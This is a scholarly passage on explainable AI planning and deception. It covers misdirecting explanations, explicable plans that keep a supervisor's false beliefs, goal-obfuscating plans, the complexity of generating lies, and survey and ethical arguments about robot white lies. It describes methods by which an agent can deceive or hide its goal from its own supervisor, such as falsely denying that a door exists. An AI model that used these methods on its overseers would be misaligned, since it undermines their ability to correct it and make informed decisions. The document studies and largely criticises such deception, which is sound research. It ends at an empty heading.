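So far the robot and the supervisor have described the building in the same terms. Many modern systems learn their own internal representations, which may not translate into anything a person would recognise. The textbook describes a way to explain such a system's decisions afterwards, in words the user supplies. Its example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character has to get past a skull to reach a key.

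The user gives the system a list of concepts, such as "there is a skull on the left", with a classifier for each one that detects whether it holds on a given screen. The user then proposes a foil: instead of jumping over the skull, why not just walk left? The system runs this in a simulator and finds that it fails. To find out why, it does the following:

1. It lists the concepts that are absent at the moment of failure. The action may have failed because it needs one of them.
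2. It samples other situations in which walking left works.
3. It crosses off any concept that is absent in one of those situations, since the action evidently doesn't need it.

If "no skull on the left" is the only concept remaining, the system's explanation is that the character can walk left only when no skull is there. If no concept remains, the user's list lacked the right one, and the system prompts the user for more.

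The same approach works for foils that succeed but cost too much. For a foil in which the character attacks the skull, the system looks for the lowest cost of attacking across sampled situations with a skull on the left. It then reports that attacking costs at least 500, while the entire original plan costs 20. The 500 is an estimate, because the sample may have missed a lower-cost case, and the method includes a way to calculate how much confidence the estimate warrants.

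An explanation like this can be accurate about the game and still be unfaithful, because the system presents a model that it never explicitly used to decide. Sreedharan and colleagues also point to LIME, a popular method that explains a complicated classifier's decision by building a simple formula to approximate the classifier's behaviour around that case.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. A user who asks whether walking left would have worked gets a good answer, but one who wants to predict what the agent will do next may be misled into thinking that it recognises skulls and avoids them. If the agent instead responds to some pattern of pixels that usually appears with a skull, it could walk into a skull on a screen that looks different. Citing a true consideration that wasn't the actual reason is called misdirection, and it also occurs in agents built on language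 models.

### Choosing a plan that needs no explanation

The robot can also avoid explaining anything by taking the route the supervisor expects, which gives the supervisor no reason to ask why. Planning researchers call such a plan explicable. In the pool example, it is route A, which has a cost of 3 on the supervisor's map and 10 in the robot's model, 2 more than route C. The robot clears its way through the rubble and reaches the pool.

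The supervisor also learns nothing. By clearing a path, the robot has made the map right about route A, but the supervisor is still wrong about the rubble on B and E and about the wall. They may think the robot covered the distance at a cost of 3 and plan its next job accordingly. An MCE would have corrected two of the four mistakes. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* remarks in a footnote that explicable decisions hide all the person's misconceptions.

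Whether a robot explains itself or conforms to expectations can depend on the cost its designer assigns to communication. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe agents that weigh the length of an explanation against the extra cost of the expected plan. If each statement costs the robot c, taking C and giving the MCE costs 8 + 2c, while taking A without explaining costs 10. The robot explains when c is below 1 and conforms when it is above. A designer who set c high because radio time was scarce would get a robot that kept its supervisor uninformed, perhaps without the designer having considered that effect.

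This depends on what the supervisor can see. If they watched the robot clearing rubble, they would realise the map was wrong. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, point out that an agent can keep its behaviour explicable by making sure the observer doesn't see its unexpected actions.

A plan that matches expectations can also hide the agent's goal. Suppose the supervisor sends the robot to photograph the pool, but its real goal, as in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, is to sit beside the water. Both goals take it to the pool, so the plan looks right to the supervisor. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues note that the usual definition of an explicable plan allows this. It assumes that the observer has a goal in mind for the agent, but that goal may not be the real one. The supervisor will find out only when the two goals call for different actions, for instance when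 the supervisor asks the robot to come back.

### What an observer infers from behaviour

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, give a mathematical account of how a plan changes what people believe. The observer starts with several hypotheses about the agent, each a possible model of its goals, abilities and surroundings. After seeing some behaviour τ, the observer updates the probability of each hypothesis M by Bayes' rule:

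- P(M | τ) ∝ P(τ | M) × P(M)

The observer also has one special hypothesis, M₀, which is that the agent fits none of the models they had in mind. M₀ treats every possible behaviour as equally likely, as if the agent acted at random, and it starts with a low probability. The account then defines scores for different kinds of behaviour, up to a scaling factor:

- **Explicable:** 1 − P(M₀ | τ), the probability that one of the observer's own models is right.
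- **Legible:** the probability, given τ, that the observer assigns to the true value of some feature of the agent, such as its goal, not counting M₀.
- **Deceptive:** −P(R | τ), where R is the agent's actual model. The score rises as the observer's belief in the truth falls.
- **Obfuscating:** the entropy of the observer's beliefs given τ, which is highest when every hypothesis seems equally likely.

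In the pool example, suppose the supervisor is 90% sure that the robot is heading for the pool and that the map is right, and gives M₀ the other 10%. A common assumption is that an agent chooses a plan with probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), where a higher β means that it chooses low-cost plans more reliably. With β = 1 and the costs on the map, route A has a probability of 88% under the supervisor's main hypothesis, route B 12% and route C 0.6%. Under M₀, each route has a probability of one third. If the robot takes A, the supervisor's confidence in the main hypothesis rises from 90% to 96%. If the robot takes C without explanation, that confidence falls to 14%.

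The supervisor's main hypothesis is wrong because the map is wrong. Seeing the expected route has made them more confident in that hypothesis, whereas if they had seen the surprising route, they would have correctly realised that they were missing something. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues accept that explicable behaviour can count as deception for this reason, though they say it could be called a white lie if the aim is only to make the interaction easier. They also describe a milder version, in which the agent picks whichever of its optimal plans best fits the person's expectations. The plan is still optimal, but it sustains the person's mistaken beliefs. The robot in the pool example doesn't have this option, since C is its only optimal plan.

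The deception score doesn't distinguish A from C. The robot's actual model isn't among the supervisor's hypotheses, so the supervisor gives it zero probability whatever the robot does, and both routes get the highest possible score. Separating them would require measuring how confident the supervisor becomes in a false model.

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), an earlier version of this work, tested some of its predictions with online participants, who watched a simulated office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. In one study, the robot took a roundabout path that made it impossible to reach the mail. Older definitions would count this as a clear signal that it wanted the coffee. But the office also contained a plant and a bin, and the researchers had told participants that the robot might have other tasks. Of 30 participants, 27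 concluded that it wanted neither the coffee nor the mail. When the robot took a more natural path towards the coffee, 28 of 31 correctly guessed that it wanted the coffee.

This suggests that people draw the intended conclusion from behaviour only if it looks sensible. The same would apply to a robot trying to mislead them, since an exaggerated detour towards a false goal would make them suspect they had misunderstood the robot altogether.

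Another of the studies compared a path that could lead to either the coffee or the mail with one that could lead only to the coffee. Participants were about equally unsurprised by both, with average ratings of 2.2 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale. With just over 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference, but the result fits the theory's prediction that people can find behaviour normal without knowing its purpose. A supervisor who isn't surprised by a robot's behaviour therefore may not have understood its goal.

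More generally, on this account, observers can't tell from behaviour alone whether it is leading them to a true or false conclusion. Suppose one robot walks towards the coffee because it wants coffee, and another, which doesn't want coffee, takes the same steps to make people think it does. The observer sees the same τ in both cases and ends up with the same probabilities. Only the first robot's behaviour counts as legible, but applying that label requires knowing the robot's actual goal, which is what the observer was trying to work out.

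This assumes that the observer doesn't expect the robot to take their beliefs into account. If a supervisor knew that the robot picked routes to match the map, an expected route would be weaker evidence that the map was right. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues leave this case out because it requires reasoning about what each party believes about the other's beliefs, which quickly becomes complicated.

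### Plans that hide a goal

Some planning research studies how agents can hide information from observers, usually because the observers are adversaries. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot has to fetch a particular medical kit while an opponent tracks it with a coarse location sensor. The robot looks for a path whose sensor readings would fit a trip to either of two kits. A plan is called k-ambiguous if what the observer sees is consistent with at least k goals.

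An opponent with a copy of the planning program could still work out the goal by running the program on each candidate goal and seeing which one produces the same readings. To prevent this, the robot picks one of the k goals at random, plans as if that were its goal, and then finds a path to its real goal that gives the same readings. If the goals are independent, the opponent's chance of identifying the real goal is at most 1 in k.

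Deception in this research goes further and makes a false goal look more likely than the real one. It is hard to sustain against an observer who sees everything, because the robot eventually has to reach its real goal. The deception can last only until the robot enters an area around the real goal where that goal becomes the most likely explanation of its path.

A single plan can also inform one observer while hiding the goal from another. In another of the textbook's examples, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, and each of two factories, A and B, holds two of the four. A friendly observer can use barcodes to tell which factory each package came from, but a hostile one can't tell the packages apart. If the truck loads both packages from factory A, the friendly observer knows which two it is carrying, while the hostile one is left with six possible pairs. The designer tells the program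 which observers are friendly and which are hostile, and if the designer listed the truck's own supervisor as hostile, the program would hide the delivery from the supervisor too.

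## How hard it is to compute a lie

A program that is allowed to lie has more possible explanations to consider than one that must tell the truth. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* that "computationally it is always much easier to tell the truth". They support this with a passage from *The Curious Incident of the Dog in the Night-Time*, a novel whose narrator observes that only one thing happened at a given time and place, while infinitely many things didn't. Sreedharan and colleagues repeat the claim more cautiously in their textbook, writing that telling the truth "might be an easier strategy".

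But a liar doesn't have to consider every falsehood, only to find one that works.

### Counting the possible explanations

The 2019 argument compares upper limits on how many models each search might have to examine. Let d be the number of statements on which the agent's model and the mental model differ, and let r and h be the total number of statements in each. The limits grow as follows:

- **Honest search:** 2^d models
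- **Search that may lie:** 2^(r + h) models

The first limit counts every way of making or omitting each true correction. The second counts every way of keeping or dropping each statement found in either model. This limit is higher than it needs to be, because it counts shared statements twice. Even so, a lying agent usually has far more possible explanations to search than a truthful one, since two models of the same building tend to agree about most things.

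In the pool example, seven yes-or-no facts describe the building: whether door D exists, whether the wall is intact, and whether there is rubble at D and on each of A, B, C and E. That gives 128 possible models. The supervisor's map is wrong about four of the seven facts, so an honest robot can produce only 16 models.

Both searches start from the map and try smaller sets of changes first. The table shows how many models there are at each distance from the map and how many of them make C the best route if each heap of rubble costs 7 to clear.

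| Changes to the map | Truthful models | Truthful models that justify C | All models | All models that justify C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 21 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 35 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 35 | 18 |
| 5 to 7 | – | – | 29 | 12 |
| Total | 16 | 3 | 128 | 57 |

A robot that may lie checks the map and then the seven models that are one change away. Two of those seven justify C, one with no door D and one with rubble at door D, so the robot examines at most 8 models. An honest robot checks the map, four models with one change and up to six with two, or up to 11 in total. If each robot tries models with the same number of changes in random order, the liar examines 3.7 models on average and the honest robot 8.5, even though the liar has eight times as many models to choose from.

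A larger search space does not necessarily mean a longer search. The liar can use true changes as well as false ones, so its shortest explanation is never longer than the shortest honest one, and in this example it is shorter. Models that justify the plan also make up 45% of the liar's space, compared with 19% of the honest one.

A lying agent has more candidates to check at each explanation size. Suppose a bigger task has 100 yes-or-no facts, the person is wrong about ten of them, and the shortest honest explanation has three changes. An honest search examines at most 176 models. A search for a lie examines at most 101 if a one-change lie exists, but up to 5,051 if the shortest lie has two changes. In this task, lying lowers the maximum only if one false change can replace three true ones.

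With good search methods, the length of the search also depends less on the size of the space. In the 2017 experiments by Chakraborti and colleagues, ten differences gave 1,024 possible truthful models, but the search for a minimally monotonic explanation (MME) expanded only 32 to 128 of them in four block-stacking problems. Once the program found a set of omissions that made the plan look wrong, it skipped every larger set containing that one.

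Being honest reduces the number of models a robot has to search only to the extent that the person is already right. If the supervisor's map were wrong about all seven facts, the honest robot would also have 128 models to consider.

### Two questions in one

The number of models doesn't reflect the work of checking each one, which Chakraborti and colleagues identified as the main bottleneck. To accept a set of changes, the program must show that the plan is optimal in the changed model.

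In 2022, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, worked out how hard the honest problem is. They assumed that every action has the same cost and asked whether some set of exactly k true changes makes the agent's plan optimal in the mental model. They proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete (read "sigma-two-P-complete"). The name refers to a class of problems that combine two questions:

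1. Is there a set of k changes…
2. …such that no cheaper plan exists?

If the robot only had to make route C look possible, it would be easy to check a proposed set of changes by following the plan step by step. Problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check form the class NP. Model reconciliation goes beyond NP because the robot must also make route C look optimal. Finding one better plan is enough to show that an explanation fails, but confirming that it works means ruling out every better plan, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

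"Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. Computer scientists generally believe, but have not proved, that such problems are harder than those in NP and that no fast method solves all of them. This describes the worst case, but many individual problems, such as the pool example, are easy.

The difficulty comes from the limit on the explanation's size. Without that limit, the agent can always give the full model patch, which takes time linear in the size of the models.

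### Which parts of the proof apply to lies

The first half of the proof shows that the problem is no harder than others in its class, by translating it into a logical formula. One set of variables represents the changes and another represents the possible cheaper plans. Whether a change is true affects only whether it is on the list of changes that the formula allows. If a designer adds false changes that introduce no new actions or kinds of fact, the translation still works. Finding a lie of limited size therefore belongs to the same class as finding a truth of limited size, even though the liar has exponentially more models to choose from.

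The second half of the proof shows that the problem is as hard as any in the class, by turning any formula of the right form into an explanation problem. This half fails for lies. In the planning tasks it constructs, every cheaper plan must meet a list of conditions, and only three actions can meet any given condition. An honest agent can't deny that those actions work, but a liar can block every cheaper plan by denying that the three actions for one condition have the required effect. Three false statements therefore justify the plan for any formula, so solving the liar's problem reveals nothing about the formula.

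This doesn't prove that lying is easier in general, since a differently constructed task might resist the trick. Sreedharan and colleagues named the generation of lies as a direction for future work. Two of them have since returned to it with Huanghua Sheng: the programme of ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026), a workshop on human-aware and explainable planning held in Dublin in June, lists their paper *How Hard Is It to Lie in Model Reconciliation?*

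Dropping the truth requirement doesn't make every related problem easy. Lin and Bercher's *Change the World* (2021) studies how to alter a planning model so that a plan supplied by a user becomes valid. The alterations don't have to match any true model, and the plan doesn't have to be optimal. Even so, most versions of the problem are NP-complete.

The other result comes from research on attacks on road and computer networks. In a problem called Force Path Cut, an attacker removes links from a network until a chosen route is the shortest one left. A robot that justifies its route by falsely declaring as few roads closed as possible must solve the same problem. *PATHATTACK* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-complete when links can be travelled in both directions, even though finding the shortest route in a network is easy.

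Approximate answers are easier to get. *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* (2022) presents a fast algorithm that performed well on real and artificial networks and whose guarantee weakens slowly as the problem grows. It also shows that no fast algorithm is likely to guarantee an answer within 9% of the minimum.

Force Path Cut is hard because it requires finding the fewest closures, whether or not the closures are real. An honest robot would face the same problem in a city where every road off its route really was closed.

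### Lying at any length

If its explanation can be any length, an agent with an optimal plan can lie with very little computation. It corrects the listener about the starting state, the goal and the actions in its own plan, then says that every other action is impossible. Any plan the listener still considers possible would also work in the agent's model at the same cost, so none can have a lower cost than the agent's optimal plan. The agent therefore doesn't need to identify any rival plans.

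An honest agent can justify an optimal plan just as easily with the full patch. A liar benefits because the same method often justifies a bad plan too, such as going through the pump room when the building has no rubble.

*Strategic Deception in Agents* (Christian, 2004), a master's thesis, contains an early version of this idea. It describes a program that tries to get another agent to adopt a particular plan. If the other agent might prefer a competing plan, the program lies about something the competing plan needs in order to work.

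The method fails if the plan contains wasted steps. Suppose the robot goes into the pump room, comes out, and then goes back through it to the pool. Closing the other routes doesn't justify the detour, because the supervisor can see that the robot could have walked straight through. The robot would need to invent a reason for coming out, such as having to fetch a key.

### Turning the search into a game

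Most programs for model reconciliation still try one set of changes after another. *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) instead translates the whole task into a single problem that existing planners can solve.

Their first translation uses Stackelberg planning, in which a leader acts first and a follower then tries to reach a goal. The leader's aim is to make the follower fail. It works like this:

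1. The leader chooses up to k true corrections to the mental model.
2. The leader carries out the plan being explained in the corrected model.
3. The follower starts from the same corrected model and tries to reach the original goal in fewer steps. It wins if it succeeds or if the leader's plan didn't work.

If routes in the pool example are measured in steps, the leader takes C in 8 steps, and the follower needs a route of at most 7 to do better. When the leader reports only the rubble on A, the follower takes B in 5 steps and wins. When the leader reports the rubble on both A and B, the follower has no route short enough, so the explanation is complete.

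The two problems are closely matched. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024), Behnke and Steinmetz showed that Stackelberg planning is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete when plan length is suitably limited.

The second translation uses fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, in which an action can have several outcomes and the planner needs a policy that succeeds whichever one occurs. Here the outcomes represent every possible next step of a shorter plan. A policy can succeed in all cases only if no shorter plan reaches the goal.

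Sreedharan and Bercher tested both translations on 100 problems from four standard planning domains, with five random differences between the models and a 30-minute limit per problem. The Stackelberg version solved all 100, the FOND version solved 18, and an earlier method based on propositional logic solved 70.

The usual breadth-first search, which tries smaller explanations first, also solved all 100. It was faster than the Stackelberg version on half of the twenty underlying tasks, and on the largest air-travel task it averaged 50 seconds, compared with 328. Sreedharan and Bercher attribute this to the explanations being short, averaging between 1 and 3.6 changes. With five differences, there are also only 32 truthful models, so the search could never take very long.

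These experiments tested only true corrections, but a designer could let the leader lie by adding an action for each false statement, without changing the rest of the translation. The list of actions would grow in proportion to the number of facts, while breadth-first search might have to check thousands of extra models. The translation might therefore help a liar more than it helped the honest agents in these tests.

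*Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling* (Cates and Sreedharan, 2026) uses model-based lie generation to study attackers who have already infiltrated an organisation.

### Finding a lie that people believe

All these methods assume the listener will believe what the agent says, so "There is no door D" passes their test even if the supervisor walked through door D that morning.

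Jara-Ettinger and Berke propose that people who want to tell a believable lie have to consider what the listener might privately know. For the robot, this means estimating what the supervisor may have seen and rejecting any lie that conflicts with it. A truthful robot with a correct model can skip this work, because nothing the supervisor has correctly observed will contradict it. This saving is unrelated to the number of possible models.

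Making a lie last is harder still. Suppose the robot's explanation must hold up whatever true facts the supervisor later learns, including the truth about anything the robot lied about. Once the supervisor has discovered every falsehood, the remaining true statements must justify the plan by themselves, and must keep justifying it as the supervisor learns more. So any explanation that meets this standard contains an honest one that also meets it, and the robot could drop the lies without losing anything. In the pool example, the honest part would have to include the whole MME.

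A lie can therefore make an explanation shorter only while some facts stay hidden. For example, an explanation that relies on denying that door D exists works only until someone finds the door.

Lies also make later explanations harder to compute. The supervisor's map starts with four errors, which allow 16 truthful models. If the robot reports the rubble on A and B, two errors remain and the number of truthful models falls to 4. If it denies door D instead, the map has five errors and the number of truthful models rises to 32.

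Suppose a crew clears the rubble from route A overnight, and the robot takes that route the next day. A supervisor who heard the truth about the rubble needs one new fact, that A is now clear. A supervisor who believes there is no door D also needs one new fact, that the door exists, but this contradicts what the robot said the day before.

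## Whether white lies are acceptable: a survey and the ethical arguments

A false explanation can be shorter than a true one, so a designer might let an agent tell white lies to save time. Some researchers have surveyed the public about whether they would accept such lies, and others have debated whether the lies are ethically acceptable.

### A survey about a rescue team

In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) surveyed 147 people, who were paid $1 each, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, a conference paper published the next year, reports the same results. Participants saw the blueprint of an earthquake-damaged building in which two teammates were searching one floor for victims. They read three scenarios and rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that a teammate's behaviour was fine.

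In the first scenario, which the paper calls belief shaping, one teammate doesn't know where the other plans to search. That teammate can falsely report that a certain area is already clear, to send the other to the right-hand side of the floor and concentrate on the upper half themselves. In the second scenario, a teammate on a roundabout path tells the white lie about a blocked door to avoid listing every heap of rubble.

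In the third scenario, a teammate without a key needs to get through a locked door, so they block the other teammate's path. The other teammate has to take a longer route through the locked door, and the first follows them in. Nobody says anything false. The paper calls this stigmergy, or coordinating by changing the environment instead of communicating.

After each scenario, participants considered whether the behaviour would still be fine if the team replayed the events afterwards and the other teammate was likely to find out. They also judged a second explanation for the roundabout path, that the left and right blocks don't connect in the upper part of the map. This is true, but it is a small example of an unfaithful explanation because the teammate hadn't thought about the route in those terms while planning it.

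The survey had three versions. In one, 49 people imagined doing these things to a human teammate. In another, 50 people judged a robot that did them to a human. In the last, 48 people imagined doing them to a robot.

| Behaviour | Person to person | Robot to person | Person to robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report that an area is clear | Split | Split | Split |
| The same, likely to come out | Split | Split | Split |
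| False claim about the door | Leaning towards approval | Leaning towards approval | About 60% approve |
| The same, likely to come out | No longer positive | No longer positive | Still positive |
| True explanation invented afterwards | More than half approve, 15% object | About 10 points more approval | About 20 points more approval |
| Blocking a teammate's path | Ambivalent | More approval | About 60% approve |
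| The same, likely to come out | Less approval | Less approval | Less approval, but still the most of the three |

Most participants chose either "agree" or "disagree" when asked about the false search report. Chakraborti and Kambhampati found the same split when they combined the answers to all the questions, so an average would describe few of the participants. The combined answers were almost identical whether a person or a robot was deceiving a human, but they were about ten percentage points more favourable when the victim was a robot.

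### What the answers can support

The survey is weakest at measuring exact percentages. With 48 people in a group, an approval rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true figure could be below half. For a difference between two groups of this size, the margin is about 20 points on any one question. Combining seven questions narrows that margin somewhat, but not as much as having seven times as many participants would, because a person who dislikes lying will tend to object on every question.

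The wording of the questions also favoured approval. Participants had to say whether the lie was fine "since it achieves greater teaming performance", or since it explained the plan more effectively. Both phrases present the benefit as a fact, with no mention of what might go wrong. In the path-blocking scenario, the printed question refers to "this untrue information", although the teammate hasn't provided any.

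The version in which a robot deceives a human is the relevant one for deciding whether a robot may lie to its supervisor. Participants in that version leaned towards accepting the white lie, but stopped doing so when they learned that the human would probably find out. They may have thought that discovery would hurt the team, or that the human would have good reason to object.

Approval held up after discovery only when a robot was the one deceived. This doesn't show that people would agree to be deceived by a robot. Participants also knew the truth about the rubble from the start, so none of them had to act on a false belief or find out later that they had.

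Later accounts of the survey dropped some of these limits. The 2018 preprint concludes that the public is positive about lying for the greater good "at least at the abstract level of the thought experiment", and suggests testing whether higher stakes, such as lives saved, would change the answers. The 2019 conclusion omits that qualification. In *When is it OK for AI to lie?*, an ASU News article from the researchers' university, Kambhampati says that they "got a sense of when people are willing to be told white lies", though no survey question covered this. The textbook by Sreedharan and colleagues stays closer to the wording of the questions, saying that lay users seem open to such deception when it is guaranteed to benefit the team. But it mentions neither the two camps nor the greater tolerance for deceiving robots.

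### Later surveys

A larger survey found that people's opinions depend heavily on what the deception is for. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), 498 people each read one of three stories and rated the robot's behaviour from −100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve):

- A robot tells an elderly widow that her dead husband is still alive. The average rating was +22.7.
- A robot in a shop acts as if it is in pain while moving a heavy object. The average was −39.3.
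- A robot housekeeper in a rented home secretly records the guests. The average was −74.6.

Participants rated the robot's lie to the widow 62 out of 100 for deceptiveness. They rated the pretended pain almost the same, at 60, but disapproved of it. So people's approval of a robot's behaviour doesn't depend only on how deceptive they find it. Asked how they would justify the lie, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing the widow's feelings. Ten said that nothing could justify it, compared with 58 for the secret recording.

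Approval of a robot's lie to a widow should not be taken as support for a rescue robot's lie to its supervisor. The first lie is meant to spare the widow grief, while the second saves the robot a radio message. The supervisor also asks about the route partly to decide what to do next, whereas the widow's story doesn't involve her making plans based on what the robot says.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, found some disapproval of deceiving AI. They asked a representative sample of 589 Americans to rate the acceptability of ways of using and treating AI from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Lying to a personal AI assistant about one's preferences to get different recommendations scored 3.89, and deceiving an AI about one's identity when seeking advice scored 3.72. Ratings were lower for a company that deceived an AI about its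 intended use (2.44) and for one that gave an AI false training data to bias its results (1.50).

These ratings don't contradict the rescue survey, because people there lied to a robot for the good of a shared mission, whereas here they mostly lied for their own ends. The ratings suggest that the purpose of the lie mattered, not just that the victim was a machine.

Eriksson and colleagues also found that, among 40 uses of AI by organisations, those that people considered dishonest were much less acceptable, even after allowing for risk, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. Perceived benefit made no statistically significant difference after allowing for the other qualities. This evidence is indirect, because the items described human decisions about AI, not lies told by AI, but it gives some reason to doubt that a benefit to the team would make people overlook a lie.

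All these surveys are limited because their participants weren't the people deceived. For their systematic review of robot deception, *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi excluded studies in which people watched robots deceive others in imaginary scenarios. They wanted to know how deception affects those who experience it, and found 16 studies that measured this.

### Saving time for the team

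Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe the main argument for white lies as an appeal to the "greater good". A robot may have better sensors than its teammates or be able to compare more plans. If communication is slow and lives are at stake, a small falsehood might lead to a better result for everyone. The textbook adds that a full explanation takes time to understand as well as to send. This argument is utilitarian because it judges the lie by its consequences, and it conflicts with Kant's view that lying is always wrong.

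One can reject the argument in this case without agreeing with Kant. The survey's scenario includes a true explanation about as short as the lie, namely that the two blocks don't connect in the upper part of the map. In the pool example, the robot could truthfully say, "There is rubble on both routes behind door D", which is hardly longer than the lie, "There is no door D". A planner counts the true explanation as two changes to the supervisor's model because it lists rubble route by route, but the supervisor hears one sentence. Designers can therefore often shorten explanations by improving how the robot summarises facts.

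The false search report doesn't save many words either, since the teammate could just say "I'll take the upper half." It does avoid negotiation, which Chakraborti and Kambhampati list as one of its advantages. But the honest message lets the other teammate disagree, and they might have a good reason, such as having heard a voice from that part of the building. The lie is also dangerous. If the teammate who told it is injured before reaching the area, nobody else will search there, because everyone believes it is clear.

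The argument is much stronger in an emergency that leaves no time for the truth. Suppose a wall is about to fall, and the robot shouts "Fire!" because it has found that people run from fire but stop to ask questions when warned about a wall. Many people would think it wrong for a rule to forbid this lie. The robot can correct the false belief a minute later, and the person it saved would probably thank it. A designer could allow lies in such emergencies without allowing them whenever they would shorten an explanation.

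Chakraborti and Kambhampati also mention that a robot needn't feel bad about misleading a teammate, so using a robot removes the moral difficulty of having to lie. This helps only the liar, because the person who hears the lie ends up with the same false belief whether a robot or a human tells it. The people in the survey also judged robots that deceived humans much as they judged humans who did so.

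### Whether robots need to be able to deceive

Other researchers argue that robots must be able to deceive to get along with people. Kambhampati told ASU News that white lies are "part of the societal lubricant", and gave the example of a guest who doesn't like the food but doesn't tell the cook. Gizmodo highlighted an essay with a similar thesis, "White Lies and Silver Tongues: Why Robots Need to Deceive (and How)", from the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*. Will Bridewell, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, wrote it with Alistair Isaac, a lecturer in mind and cognition at the University of Edinburgh.

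*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* sets out Isaac and Bridewell's account in terms of norms. A standing norm, such as honesty, guides what an agent normally does, but a superseding norm can override it in a particular situation. If a depressed friend asks about a new haircut, for example, the duty to support them may override the duty to be frank. On this view, a robot that can't deceive is socially incompetent, because always putting honesty first would sometimes require it to break a more important norm.

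The view still has supporters. *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI*, a workshop at the IEEE RO-MAN robotics conference in Japan in August 2026, proposed that white lies and deliberate errors by robots can reduce distress and improve therapy and teaching. *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, a Georgia Tech thesis, adds that if lying often works for people, robots that learn social skills from them may learn to lie anyway.

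But the account justifies a lie only when honesty conflicts with something more important, and in a route explanation it usually doesn't. The robot in the pool example can be honest, brief and helpful. Listeners also rely more on an answer about the route than on one about the haircut or the dinner. Most people know that compliments to a host are partly politeness and discount them, but a supervisor who asks why the robot is going through the pump room expects facts.

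People can also easily find a superseding norm after the event. In the 2024 survey, 23 people justified the robot's secret recording by mentioning robberies or safety, even though participants disapproved of this behaviour most. Most participants who read that story also named someone other than the robot as deceptive, usually the property owner. The researchers conclude that people need to ask whose goals a robot's deception serves. Esposito and colleagues go further and hold that a robot can't, strictly speaking, deceive anyone. They consider it an instrument of deception and place all the responsibility on its developers.

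### The comparison with medicine

Chakraborti and Kambhampati use medicine as their case study, the profession that has debated helpful deception the longest. They quote an ancient Hippocratic text that advises doctors to conceal most things from patients, because many have got worse after hearing their prognosis. They also quote the nineteenth-century physician Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that patients have no more right to all the truth a doctor knows than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag.

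Both quotations defend withholding information, which is selective explanation rather than lying. Prescribing a placebo is closer to a white lie, because the doctor lets the patient believe in a treatment that has no clinical effect. According to Chakraborti and Kambhampati, medical ethicists would allow this as a rare exception when the illness often responds to placebos, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription.

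The denial of door D fails the second condition because the robot could tell the truth, which works just as well and puts nobody at risk. Patients can also get better because they believe in a placebo, whereas believing that there is no door doesn't help a supervisor and only stops them from objecting.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe medical treatment as a kind of performance that the doctor directs and the patient knowingly takes part in, with the aim of making the patient independent again. They acknowledge that human-machine relationships generally lack this shared understanding, and call their own position on robot deception "patronizing". They also note that support for deception in medicine has fallen considerably among both doctors and patients. Anyone who looks to medicine for guidance on white lies therefore has to explain why robots should adopt a practice that doctors have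 been giving up.

The law on medical consent gives a reason to object to the lie about door D, even though route C really was the best and an honest explanation would have led the supervisor to approve it too. In *Chester v Afshar*, an English case from 2004 that the paper discusses, a surgeon was liable for not warning a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient didn't have to prove that she would never have had the operation if she had known. By analogy, the supervisor has an interest in making the decision on true information, whether or not it would change the decision. The analogy isn't exact, since surgeons have a legal duty to warn their patients and a robot's duties depend on what the team has arranged.

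### When the agent is wrong

A robot that lies for its supervisor's benefit has to be right about what would benefit them. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that it may be wrong because of a faulty sensor, out-of-date information or an oversight in its calculations. They expect people to be much more critical of a robot that chose to lie and caused harm than of one that made an honest mistake.

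Lying also makes such mistakes harder to catch. Suppose the rubble that the robot sees on route A is really a dark plastic sheet that builders hung across the corridor. If the robot reports rubble, the supervisor can answer, "That's just a sheet, push through it", and the robot can take A at a cost of 3 instead of C at a cost of 8. If the robot says that there is no door D, they never discuss the corridor. An honest explanation shows the supervisor what the robot believes, so each has a chance to correct the other.

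A defender of white lies can reply that a good robot will rarely be wrong. If it makes a mistake like this once in 20 missions, and the supervisor would always have caught it, lying adds an average of 0.25 to the cost of each mission. Saving a message could be worth more than that when radio time is very limited. The designer could also let the robot lie only when it is highly confident. Sreedharan and colleagues call for research into when a system could be confident enough.

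However, besides being confident about the building, the robot would have to predict what the supervisor will do with the false belief, whom they will repeat it to and how long they will believe it. The planning model that the robot uses to choose a route includes none of this. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe uncertainty about the consequences of a lie as the main concern of those who reject the greater-good argument.

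### Trust over many explanations

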